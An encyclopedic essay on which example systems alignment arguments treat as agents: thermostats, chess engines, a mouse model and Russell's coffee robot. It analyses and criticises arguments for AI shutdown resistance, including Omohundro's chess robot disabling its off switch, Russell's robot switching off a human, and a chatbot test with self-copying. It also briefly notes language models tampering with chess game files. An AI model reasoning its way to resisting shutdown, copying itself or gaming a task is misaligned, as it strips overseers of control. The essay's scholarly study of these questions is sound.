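# The examples of agents that AI alignment arguments rely on

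## What makes something a central case of agency

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their designers and users intend. Many of its arguments concern agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, but researchers disagree about which systems qualify. They often start from a central case, an example they consider a clear instance of agency, and attribute its features to systems that do not yet exist or that nobody understands well. A borderline case is one that competent users of the word "agent" hesitate to classify.

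The choice of starting example can greatly affect the answer to questions such as whether an advanced AI system would resist an attempt to switch it off.

Someone who pictures a thermostat will not expect an agent to resist being unplugged. A thermostat turns a heater on and off as the temperature crosses a set point, and it can't detect its plug or stop anyone from pulling it.

People disagree about whether a chess engine is a central case of agency. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) opened a widely read paper with a chess-playing robot and claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the reasoning by saying that a machine whose goal is good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is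 off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, rejects this. It argues that a chess program searches a space of moves and positions that its programmers defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. Such a program can't protect its power cable by making a legal chess move. The post grants that a program with a wider space of actions might find the tactics that Omohundro fears. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different machines, since Omohundro means a robot that acts in the world for the sake of chess, while the post means a program that can only make chess moves.

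Someone who pictures an agent as a person will probably expect it to want to survive, since people normally want to go on living. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this comparison when he described a chatbot's reaction to a shutdown notice: "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that remark and his later defence of it, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive. That defence no longer relies on the comparison with people, and amounts to Omohundro's argument about chess. The human example also supports the opposite conclusion. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun trace the survival instinct to evolution and conclude that AI, which never had to evolve, lacks it.

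### Four jobs for an example

These disputes are hard to settle partly because authors use examples for four different purposes. An example can prove that something is possible, supply an intuition, test a proposed definition, or serve as an experimental system. An example that works for one purpose often doesn't work for the others.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a proof that a robot can have an incentive to disable a human without a built-in survival instinct. He gave it in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example was a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the states of a small world, the actions available in each state, the chances of each result and the rewards. The only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, with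 probability e, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the robot would otherwise always fetch the coffee and success is worth 1, leaving the human alone has an expected value of 1 − e, while pressing the button has a value of 1. Pressing the button therefore has the higher value whenever e is above zero.

Zador questioned whether this is the optimal solution, since real humans retaliate and could build robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that it is optimal in the model as he defined it. He is right, and that is enough for a proof of possibility. Zador's better point was about frequency. If the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 will do, but they are hardly a natural or likely answer. Russell's model doesn't show how often real designs resemble it. Even inside the model, the result holds only if pressing the button has no drawback.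 If pressing it delayed the coffee, and late coffee counted for slightly less, then leaving the human alone would be better for a small enough e.

Three terms from this example recur throughout the subject. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions, such as “press the button, then fetch the coffee”. Reward is the number a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. A goal is the outcome a system's behaviour serves to bring about. Russell built his toy model so that reward and goal match. In a trained system they can differ, because training may strengthen behaviour that earned reward for some incidental reason.

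Omohundro's chess robot mainly gives readers an intuition. He said he chose chess because the goal is simple to understand and seems harmless. The reader is supposed to feel that if even this goal leads to trouble, most goals will. He extended the reasoning to companies, insect hives and bacteria, and set aside "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems. Such intuitions are useful for finding an argument, but they are weak evidence because they depend on details that the reader fills in, and the Utrecht author filled them in differently.

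An example that tests a definition can be contrived, because a single clear counterexample is enough to show that the definition is wrong. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but no one would call it an agent, so a definition that counts it as one is wrong.

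An experimental system is something that researchers intervene on and measure, as biologists do with fruit flies, and the chatbot in Hinton's story is an example. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had instructed it to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email announcing that it would be shut down because the company no longer shared that goal, along with an explanation of how it might copy itself to a new server. The experiment provides evidence about a real system, which Russell's model can't. But because the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the means of escape, the chatbot's behavior is weak evidence about whether a wish to survive would arise without them.

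### Why definitions have not replaced examples

If researchers agreed on a definition of an agent, the choice of example would hardly matter, because they could check whether a given system met the definition. But there are many proposed definitions, and Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier ones. Alex Flint's describes an optimising system as one that reliably ends up in one of a few target states, which leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which part is its surroundings. Richard Ngo's requires self-awareness, planning and four other properties, each open to interpretation. Researchers choose between such definitions by trying them on cases where they already feel sure of the answer, so the choice of examples still matters. Kenton and colleagues do this with their rock, and they also remark that, before any theory, humans might be the most prototypical agent.

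The definition with the strongest mathematical basis comes from economics and decision theory, where an agent is something that maximises utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a maximiser acts to make the expected number as high as possible. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that every system fits this definition. For any system, we can define a function U(h, a), where h is the entire history of the world up to some moment, that equals 1 if a is the action the system in fact takes after h and 0 otherwise. The system gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximises U. The construction works equally well for a bottle cap and for a creature that just twitches on the ground, which is the example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

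Shah's construction matters because some arguments for AI risk start from theorems on which an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it maximised some utility function, and conclude that such a machine would protect itself and gather resources. The construction shows that this conclusion does not follow from the theorems alone. A robot that twitches and a robot that tries to twitch for as long as possible both maximise a utility function, but only the second has a reason to guard its power supply. Shah does not deny that a system which competently pursues a bad goal is dangerous, but he holds that the claim that a system has such a goal needs a separate argument.

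In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic and asks when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser. He argues that a goal has to explain the behaviour more efficiently than a mechanical account does, either by making it easier to predict or by giving a shorter description. Anyone could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what one would do in its position to win. For the twitching robot, the mechanical account is shorter. A program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over, while a program that models the whole world and then picks whichever action scores 1 on Shah's function will be longer and predict no better.

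Shah replied that if this argument supported worries about AI, it would also support worries about laptops. Many of his relatives find it easiest to think of their laptops as pursuing goals, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. The objection is good against efficiency as effort, which varies with what the observer knows. It is weaker against efficiency as length, because changing the programming language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount. But efficiency as length has another problem, which Kenton and colleagues note about a related definition. When a system makes a single two-way choice, its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress. And because efficiency as length depends only on what a system actually does, it may count the rock as an agent.

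### Three stances and a lectern

The idea that we should attribute goals to a system only when doing so helps predict its behavior is older than the alignment debate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting a system, with a chess computer as the main example. The physical stance uses the system's material state and the laws of nature, as when someone predicts that a branch will break under snow. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, whatever it is made of. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict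 that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, then raised the worry that the intentional stance would credit even the lectern he was speaking from with beliefs. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, a rational agent in its position would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett answers that the stance gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. Shah's function has the same fault, since writing it down requires already knowing everything the system will do.

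Dennett also answered the objection that whether something is an agent depends only on the observer. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. When Mrs Gardner tells a caller on the telephone to pick up some wine on the way home, an ordinary listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and someone will get out with a bottle. A Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same conclusion, and without the intentional stance would miss a pattern that is really there. On this view, we choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact. Shah's relatives may therefore take the stance toward their laptops, but it will give them poor predictions of what the laptops will do next.

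However, the intentional stance favors one answer to the question about switching off, because it normally assumes that agents want to survive. Dennett wrote that we cannot suppose rational creatures normally desire their own destruction, and his later essay puts survival first among the basic desires that we ascribe to people. In the 1971 paper, he was discussing creatures on a distant planet, and he justified ascribing this desire to them by supposing that natural selection had shaped them. That justification doesn't apply to a machine that no one selected for survival. Even if the stance has predicted a system's behavior well in familiar settings, it may fail in unfamiliar ones, which are the focus of most worries about advanced AI.

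### The adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock does not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

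Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The mouse can get the cheese by ending up on the right when the cheese is there, or on the left when the cheese is there instead:

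- going right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left yields it with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If q changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese changes sides. If instead p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slips the wrong way on the ice, so its best policy is to set off left in order to land on the right. This second change is the stronger test, because an animal that merely ran towards the smell of cheese might follow the cheese from side to side but would have no reason to allow for the ice.

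In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.40 at the original settings. If q drops only to 0.6, the margin shrinks to 0.10 but right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed the test. The experimenter has to change the settings enough to make left the better choice.

The mouse must also have a chance to learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that hold across all trials, which the mouse can adapt to, from changes to a single trial after it has finished learning, which it can't. Their algorithms record which lasting changes alter the mouse's decision rule and, under suitable assumptions, can use this record to identify the decision and objective variables. This doesn't require assuming in advance that the mouse is an agent or that it likes cheese.

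The criterion is modest enough that a real mouse, which is not dangerous, would presumably meet it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Ngo has something much more strongly agentic in mind. Whether thermostats and many trained systems meet the criterion also depends on whether one counts the process that made them as part of the system.

### Questions for every case

The following questions apply to any supposed agent, from a thermostat to natural selection. What is the agent? It might be a device alone, or the device together with the people or the training process that shaped it. Where is its goal? A programmer may have written the goal into the system as a formula, or it may exist only in the designers' heads or in an observer's best description. Does the agent plan, by comparing the expected results of possible actions before it takes one? The mouse could learn to change sides by trial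 and error, without planning. Does the agent pass the adaptation test, and for which changes?

The last question is how far the agent's goal extends. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun observed that once Russell's robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, and a human can turn it off. The goal of the Utrecht author's chess program covers only the board, while the goal of Omohundro's robot extends to the power supply and every game it might play afterwards.

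## Thermostats

A thermostat is one of the simplest devices that people describe as having a goal. With its dial at 20°C, a typical one follows three rules:

- below 19.5°C, turn the heater on
- above 20.5°C, turn the heater off
- in between, leave the heater as it is

The gap between the two thresholds stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. It also means the heater may be on or off at 20°C, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm.

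Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. The heater changes the room's temperature, and the thermostat measures the new temperature and switches the heater on or off to counter any departure from the set point. Suppose the heater adds a constant 3°C an hour and the room loses a constant 1°C an hour to the outdoors. The room then takes 30 minutes to warm from 19.5°C to 20.5°C and an hour to cool back down, so the heater runs a third of the time. If someone opens a window and the loss doubles to 2°C an hour, warming takes an hour and cooling takes 30 minutes, so the heater runs two-thirds of the time. The thermostat compensates for the open window even though it measures only temperature. If the loss rises above 3°C an hour, though, the room gets colder even with the heater on all the time.

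### Purpose as feedback

The idea that feedback of this kind amounts to having a purpose comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. They proposed to study machines and animals in the same way, by looking only at what goes into them and what comes out. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, and admitted that this wording was vague. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They were more precise about teleological behaviour, which they defined as purposeful behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and its goal.

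A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition. A clock does not, even though its makers had a purpose, because its movement leads to no final condition. A gun doesn't either, because having a goal isn't part of how it works, and someone can just as well fire it at random.

Rosenblueth and colleagues never mention a thermostat, but it fits their account well if the purposeful object is the thermostat and heater together. They restrict purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and a thermostat only controls energy that the heater supplies. The pair would fall into their non-predictive class, along with an amoeba that follows whatever attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive, because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

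The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that these definitions were too loose. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. This matters little for the account of purpose, because a static object supplies no energy and so isn't active. Taylor also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", which he took to mean some mutual relationship between two things. This is a bigger problem, because almost any end state could then be a goal. A burnt-out heater in a cold room, for example, has reached a definite relationship with the room. The feedback requirement rules this case out, since nothing in the heater would correct a departure from being burnt out.

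### What a thermostat could believe

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, went further and argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that thermostats can have beliefs. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. In his view, ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, but most useful for things we understand poorly.

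McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. He defended this way of talking partly to provoke people who thought it was sloppy, but he also had criteria for ascribing beliefs. A good set of beliefs should be consistent, change in reasonable ways as observations come in, and lead to actions that serve the ascribed goal. It should also be as small as possible, so that we ascribe no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything.

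He conceded that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has only a modest benefit, but he replied that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the same beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. He also argued that ascribing beliefs helps with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was the case. A valve had stuck, and the system could not detect that it had failed to stop the hot water. Thinking about beliefs gave him sensible hypotheses to check, though a plumber who thought only about sensors and valves would have checked the same things.

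Dennett agreed that the intentional stance works on a thermostat, but called the device a "degenerate" case of an intentional system. He questioned what its beliefs are about, since nothing inside the device is specific to heat or rooms. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. At most, we can say that it registers that something is too far in one direction or the other and triggers whatever action it is connected to.

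Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It could have an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It could also choose and buy the boiler fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more connections to the world and more uses in its reasoning, but also makes the device harder to reuse for anything else. Once it would no longer work in any other setting, Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

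Dennett's argument also helps to identify the thermostat's goal. The mechanism responds only to its sensor, even though we describe its goal as a room at 20°C. If someone holds a lamp next to the sensor, the heater stays off while the room freezes. The richer device could detect shivering people and check one source of information against another, so it would make more sense to say that its goal concerned the room.

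The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, thought that Dennett should never have counted the thermostat as having wants and thoughts. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed a "unity condition": we may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if this unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The same stimulus produces the same movement every time, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. But if an animal gets food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, the only thing these episodes have in common may be that the animal does something likely to bring it food.

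The thermostat fails this condition because a single mechanism explains every episode. The switch closes whenever the reading falls below the threshold. Adding that the thermostat wanted the room to be warmer doesn't group together any events that the mechanism leaves separate. McCarthy's observation about different designs doesn't change this, since he found unity across many thermostats, while Bennett was looking for it in the behaviour of one. Dennett's enriched thermostat would do much better, because buying fuel and checking the weather stripping have different triggers but are united by helping to keep the room warm. Bennett treated the condition as a matter of degree and denied that it had anything to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. He thought thermostats didn't meet it even to a small degree.

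### A heater that cools

Opening the window doesn't apply the adaptation test to the thermostat, because the thermostat's actions still affect the world in the same way, and turning on the heater still heats the room. The thermostat kept the heater on for longer, but it followed the same rules as before.

Kenton and colleagues consider a stronger change, in which someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. In the example above, the unit now removes 3°C an hour and the room still loses 1°C an hour to the outdoors. Once the temperature drops below 19.5°C, the thermostat turns the unit on and the room cools by 4°C an hour. An hour later it is at about 15.5°C, so the unit stays on, and the room keeps getting colder until the unit can cool it no further. The thermostat is following the same rules as before, but they now increase the error they used to correct. On a hot day, the thermostat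 fails by keeping the unit off when cooling would help.

Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count an existing thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. They reach the same conclusion about most trained AI systems whose policies are frozen after training.

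This answer is reasonable, but the part of the combined system that adapts is the designers, who were already agents. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent also depends on the details of the device. An engineer could add a routine that turns the unit on, checks whether the temperature rises or falls, and reverses the rules if necessary. That thermostat would pass this particular test by itself. After his trouble with the valve, McCarthy wanted a similar system, one that would detect whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they hadn't.

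### Optimizing systems and controllers

Some alignment researchers avoid the question of where the agent ends by describing the whole system. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. A heated room fits the definition. Its target is the band from 19.5°C to 20.5°C, and its basin includes every temperature from which the heater can return it to that band. A capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system, because although the cap keeps the water in, nothing brings back any that gets out. A satellite isn't one either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

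Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways, and the thermostat is a convenient illustration of each:

- Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. The heated room recovers from an open window but not from a cut wire.
- Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it acts on. The thermostat and heater are easy to separate from the air in the room, but a growing tree has no such division.
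- Retargetability is how easily a small change gives the system a new target. Someone can turn the dial to 23°C, whereas a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley would need a different valley.

These properties come in degrees. Flint describes a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom after a push, and then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball there. The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier, so the system with the robot optimizes more strongly because it copes with more kinds of disturbance. Many intermediate systems are possible.

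An obvious objection is that a ball in a valley is hardly worth calling an optimizer. *Defining optimization* lists this as a difficult case for most definitions, which count any system that settles into a stable state, even though people are mostly interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. Flint's measures can rank the ball below the thermostat and the thermostat below the robot, but they don't establish where on that scale we should begin to worry.

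Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides these systems by how they reach their targets. Selectors try out many candidates, score them and keep the best, while controllers steer a single course of events. A thermostat is a controller because it can't heat the room, inspect the result and then go back to try something else. A manufacturer that tests twenty designs in a laboratory and sells the best one is using selection, as evolution does. Demski notes that such a search very often produces effective controllers, which fits with Kenton and colleagues' decision to include the design process.

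Demski was responding to work on learned optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. That work reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally, which excludes thermostats along with bottle caps. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but thought that the definition also left out much more powerful controllers. He arranged some examples in a series:

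- a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors and no way to act
- a thermostat, which corrects deviations
- a plant, which resembles a very complex thermostat with no explicit target
- a guided missile, which may use a simple model of where its target is
- a chess program, which searches through possible moves

Demski thought things become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program, though he gave no precise boundary and said he was still somewhat confused about the distinction. The important point for alignment is that a controller without internal search could still push the world powerfully towards a bad outcome, though not by planning to behave well until it could safely misbehave.

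### How far the example reaches

The thermostat is a good counterexample to the idea that a machine needs thoughts or feelings to pursue a goal. The example also makes it natural to think of agency as a matter of degree, because we can improve a thermostat one part at a time and it is hard to say which part turns it into an agent. Recent papers nonetheless tend to exclude thermostats.

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to model the world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3,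 which the person compares with the value of taking the bus. A thermostat makes no such comparison, but Adlam and colleagues note that Russell and Norvig's AI textbook classifies it as an agent of the most basic kind, which acts on its immediate input by fixed rules. They accept that there is no single correct concept of agency, but they are interested in the kind that people show when they deliberate.

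*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on more intuitive grounds. It acknowledges that modern thermostats can be fairly sophisticated, with some using the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change to set how much heat to supply. Some accounts of agency would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. The paper replies that most people wouldn't want to call it a true agent, because it "merely reacts" and cannot evaluate alternatives. What most people would say is weak evidence, since people disagree so much about borderline cases, but the point about alternatives doesn't depend on it.

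*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, sets a different minimum. One of its five requirements is that a system weigh what matters in its current situation in light of its commitments. A thermostat has nothing to weigh, because its only target is the one on the dial. Feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but Ferreira observes that it doesn't explain how the system settles on that target or whether it should act at all.

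The most serious reason not to generalise from thermostats to advanced AI is that thermostats have no world model. A thermostat can manage without one because its whole policy fits into three rules. Adlam and colleagues point out that a table of fixed responses becomes unworkable in a complex environment, where it would need a separate entry for every possible situation. They cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in a complex environment must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of that environment. In a related result, Richens and Everitt show that systems able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a model of cause and effect. An AI system capable enough to worry about would therefore probably have a world model.

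The thermostat doesn't resist being unplugged, because it has no instrumental goals, meaning things pursued because they help with many other goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. It can't have any, because it doesn't represent its power supply or compare a future in which it is running with one in which it isn't. Its safety is therefore not evidence that a modest goal makes a system safe. In Flint's terms, unplugging is one more disturbance, and a system that could recover from enough kinds of disturbance might recover from that one too. Dennett's enriched thermostat is a step in this direction, since it buys its own fuel to keep the room warm.

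## Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that takes a board position and returns a move. Unlike a thermostat, it compares the likely results of its options before it acts. Most twentieth-century engines did this by minimax, a procedure that Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence* (2011) traces to a 1950 article by the mathematician Claude Shannon.

The engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and stops at a chosen depth. An evaluation function scores each position at that depth, with higher scores for positions that are better for the engine. A simple version gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total from the engine's. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move with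 the lowest score and choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns.

Suppose an engine looks ahead by one move and one reply, and has two moves to choose from:

- move A allows replies that lead to positions worth +3 or −5
- move B allows replies that lead to positions worth +1 or 0

A good opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5 and B with the reply worth 0, so the engine plays B. This gives up the chance of +3, which the engine would get only if the opponent chose the weaker reply to A. If the engine examines B first and finds that it guarantees 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5 reply, without examining the other one. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value that minimax gives to the position.

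Chess is a game of perfect information, but an engine needs an evaluation function because it doesn't have time to follow every line to the end of the game. A typical master game has about 84 turns with about 38 legal moves at each, which makes more than 10^130 possible lines. The engine has to stop early, and its evaluation can leave out what happens on the very next move. If the search stops just after its queen captures a pawn, the engine might count a gain of 1 when the opponent can recapture the queen, for a net loss of 8. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they reduce it by searching further in unsettled positions.

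The engine's goal therefore sits in two places, the rules that define checkmate and the evaluation function, and in a classic engine people wrote both. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function had more than 8,000 routines, according to Illumin, an engineering magazine, and the team drew on grandmasters' games and advice because its designer was not a strong player himself. (AlphaZero and many later engines learn the evaluation instead.)

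An engine's score for a position can fail to match the result of the game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but can't do anything with them, while Black can safely move the king back and forth. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, scores the position as clearly winning for White. The score changes only when Stockfish's search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Until then, Stockfish chooses its moves using the wrong score.

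### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Dennett argued in 1971 that a chess computer's opponent could predict its moves only by taking the intentional stance. The best programs of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the code. A human opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out which move was most rational. Dennett called treating the computer this way "pragmatically necessary for prediction". A player could refuse to do so, he added, but would then lose to the computer. The same person might sensibly switch to the design stance to improve the program and to the physical stance to repair the machine.

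This is a stronger reason for ascribing goals than anyone has for a thermostat, whose three rules are enough to predict what it does. But Dennett did not think it made the computer much like a person. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer, unlike any human or animal, only plays chess.

He also admitted that his method was precarious. It gives no single answer when several moves are equally good, it fails where the program has a weakness, and it fails if the person predicting is too weak a player to find the best move. Kasparov has pointed out that a chess app on a phone can be stronger than Deep Blue was. The last problem is therefore now the usual one, since anyone who could reliably predict such a program's moves could play as well as it does.

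Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long used chess to argue that it's possible to predict the outcome of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. A beginner playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be very confident that it will win.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, makes this precise. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

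E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an advantage of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A score of 0.91 over a hundred games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

The rating formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or how either player thinks. That doesn't by itself show that the stronger player is an agent, because a casino can also forecast its yearly takings without forecasting any single spin of the wheel. But the engine's opponent, unlike the wheel, is trying to prevent the predicted outcome and may choose any legal move to do so. Knowing what the engine steers towards, and how well, is enough to predict that the opponent will probably fail. This prediction covers only what happens on the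 board, so a rating advantage of 800 points doesn't help to forecast what happens if the opponent unplugs the engine.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro thought that a chess-playing robot would do something about the plug. Written out premise by premise, his argument is roughly this:

1. The robot assigns values to possible futures, and a future with more good chess in it has a higher value.
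2. The robot takes whichever action has the highest expected value.
3. The robot's model of the world includes the robot, so it can work out that it will play no chess while it is off.
4. Some action open to it would make a shutdown less likely.
5. That action costs less chess than it saves, and nothing else in the robot's goal counts against it.

The robot therefore takes the action. Staying on has become an instrumental goal for it, even if it has no fear of death.

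Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off before the first one. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to play 800. If it disables the switch, and doing so takes as long as 10 games, it can expect to play 990. Disabling the switch is worthwhile as long as it takes less time than 200 games. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot values future games. If it values only the game in progress, and the operator always waits for a game to finish, it gains nothing by disabling the switch.

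Omohundro derived other instrumental goals in the same way. Copies of the robot on other machines could play more games. Extra computing power would improve its play, as it does for minimax engines, which Ensmenger describes as getting stronger with every generation of hardware. The robot would also protect its goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, someone tries to make the robot value draughts (checkers) as well, and it resists because it would then play less chess. He allowed exceptions, such as a robot that accepts the change because it would otherwise be shut down. He called these tendencies drives and held that they would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

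*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects to the step about protecting goals. It argues that an agent isn't irrational just because it changes its goal. Once the robot values draughts too, it no longer has the old goal, so it can't be failing to pursue a goal it has. This objection works against the idea that rationality in general requires agents to keep their goals. It seems weaker against Omohundro's robot, which has to decide whether to change its goal while it still ranks futures only by how much chess they contain.

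### What real engines can represent

A real chess engine satisfies the second premise fairly well, at least when it chooses between moves, but the other premises mostly fail. The engine assigns values to board positions, and its data include where the pieces are, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain legal and how much time is left on the clock. None of its data represent a processor, a power cable or an operator. Its only possible actions are legal moves. In the protocol that most engines use to communicate with other software, one command tells the engine to stop searching and report its best move so far, and the engine always does so. A faster minimax engine would look further ahead in chess, but it would have the same kinds of data and the same possible actions.

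Chess engines show something like instrumental goals inside the game. They generally protect the queen because it is useful in almost every plan for winning, but they give it up when they find that the sacrifice forces checkmate. Part of this behavior comes from the 9 points that a programmer assigned to the queen, but the sacrifices come from the search. Engines therefore use reasoning similar to that in Omohundro's argument, but they lack a model in which it could apply to their own survival.

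A defender of Omohundro can reply that he was writing about systems whose world model includes themselves. The Utrecht post from Responsible Intelligent Systems says this begs the question. If we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it argues, we should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. This is a fair objection to anyone who fears ordinary chess programs, but it leaves open how many future systems will satisfy Omohundro's premises. Designers have practical reasons to build systems with broad world models and many possible actions, and some language models that could run commands on a computer have already cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Researchers have also used reinforcement-learning agents to study formally a separate question, which is how many goals make it worthwhile for an agent to stay switched on.

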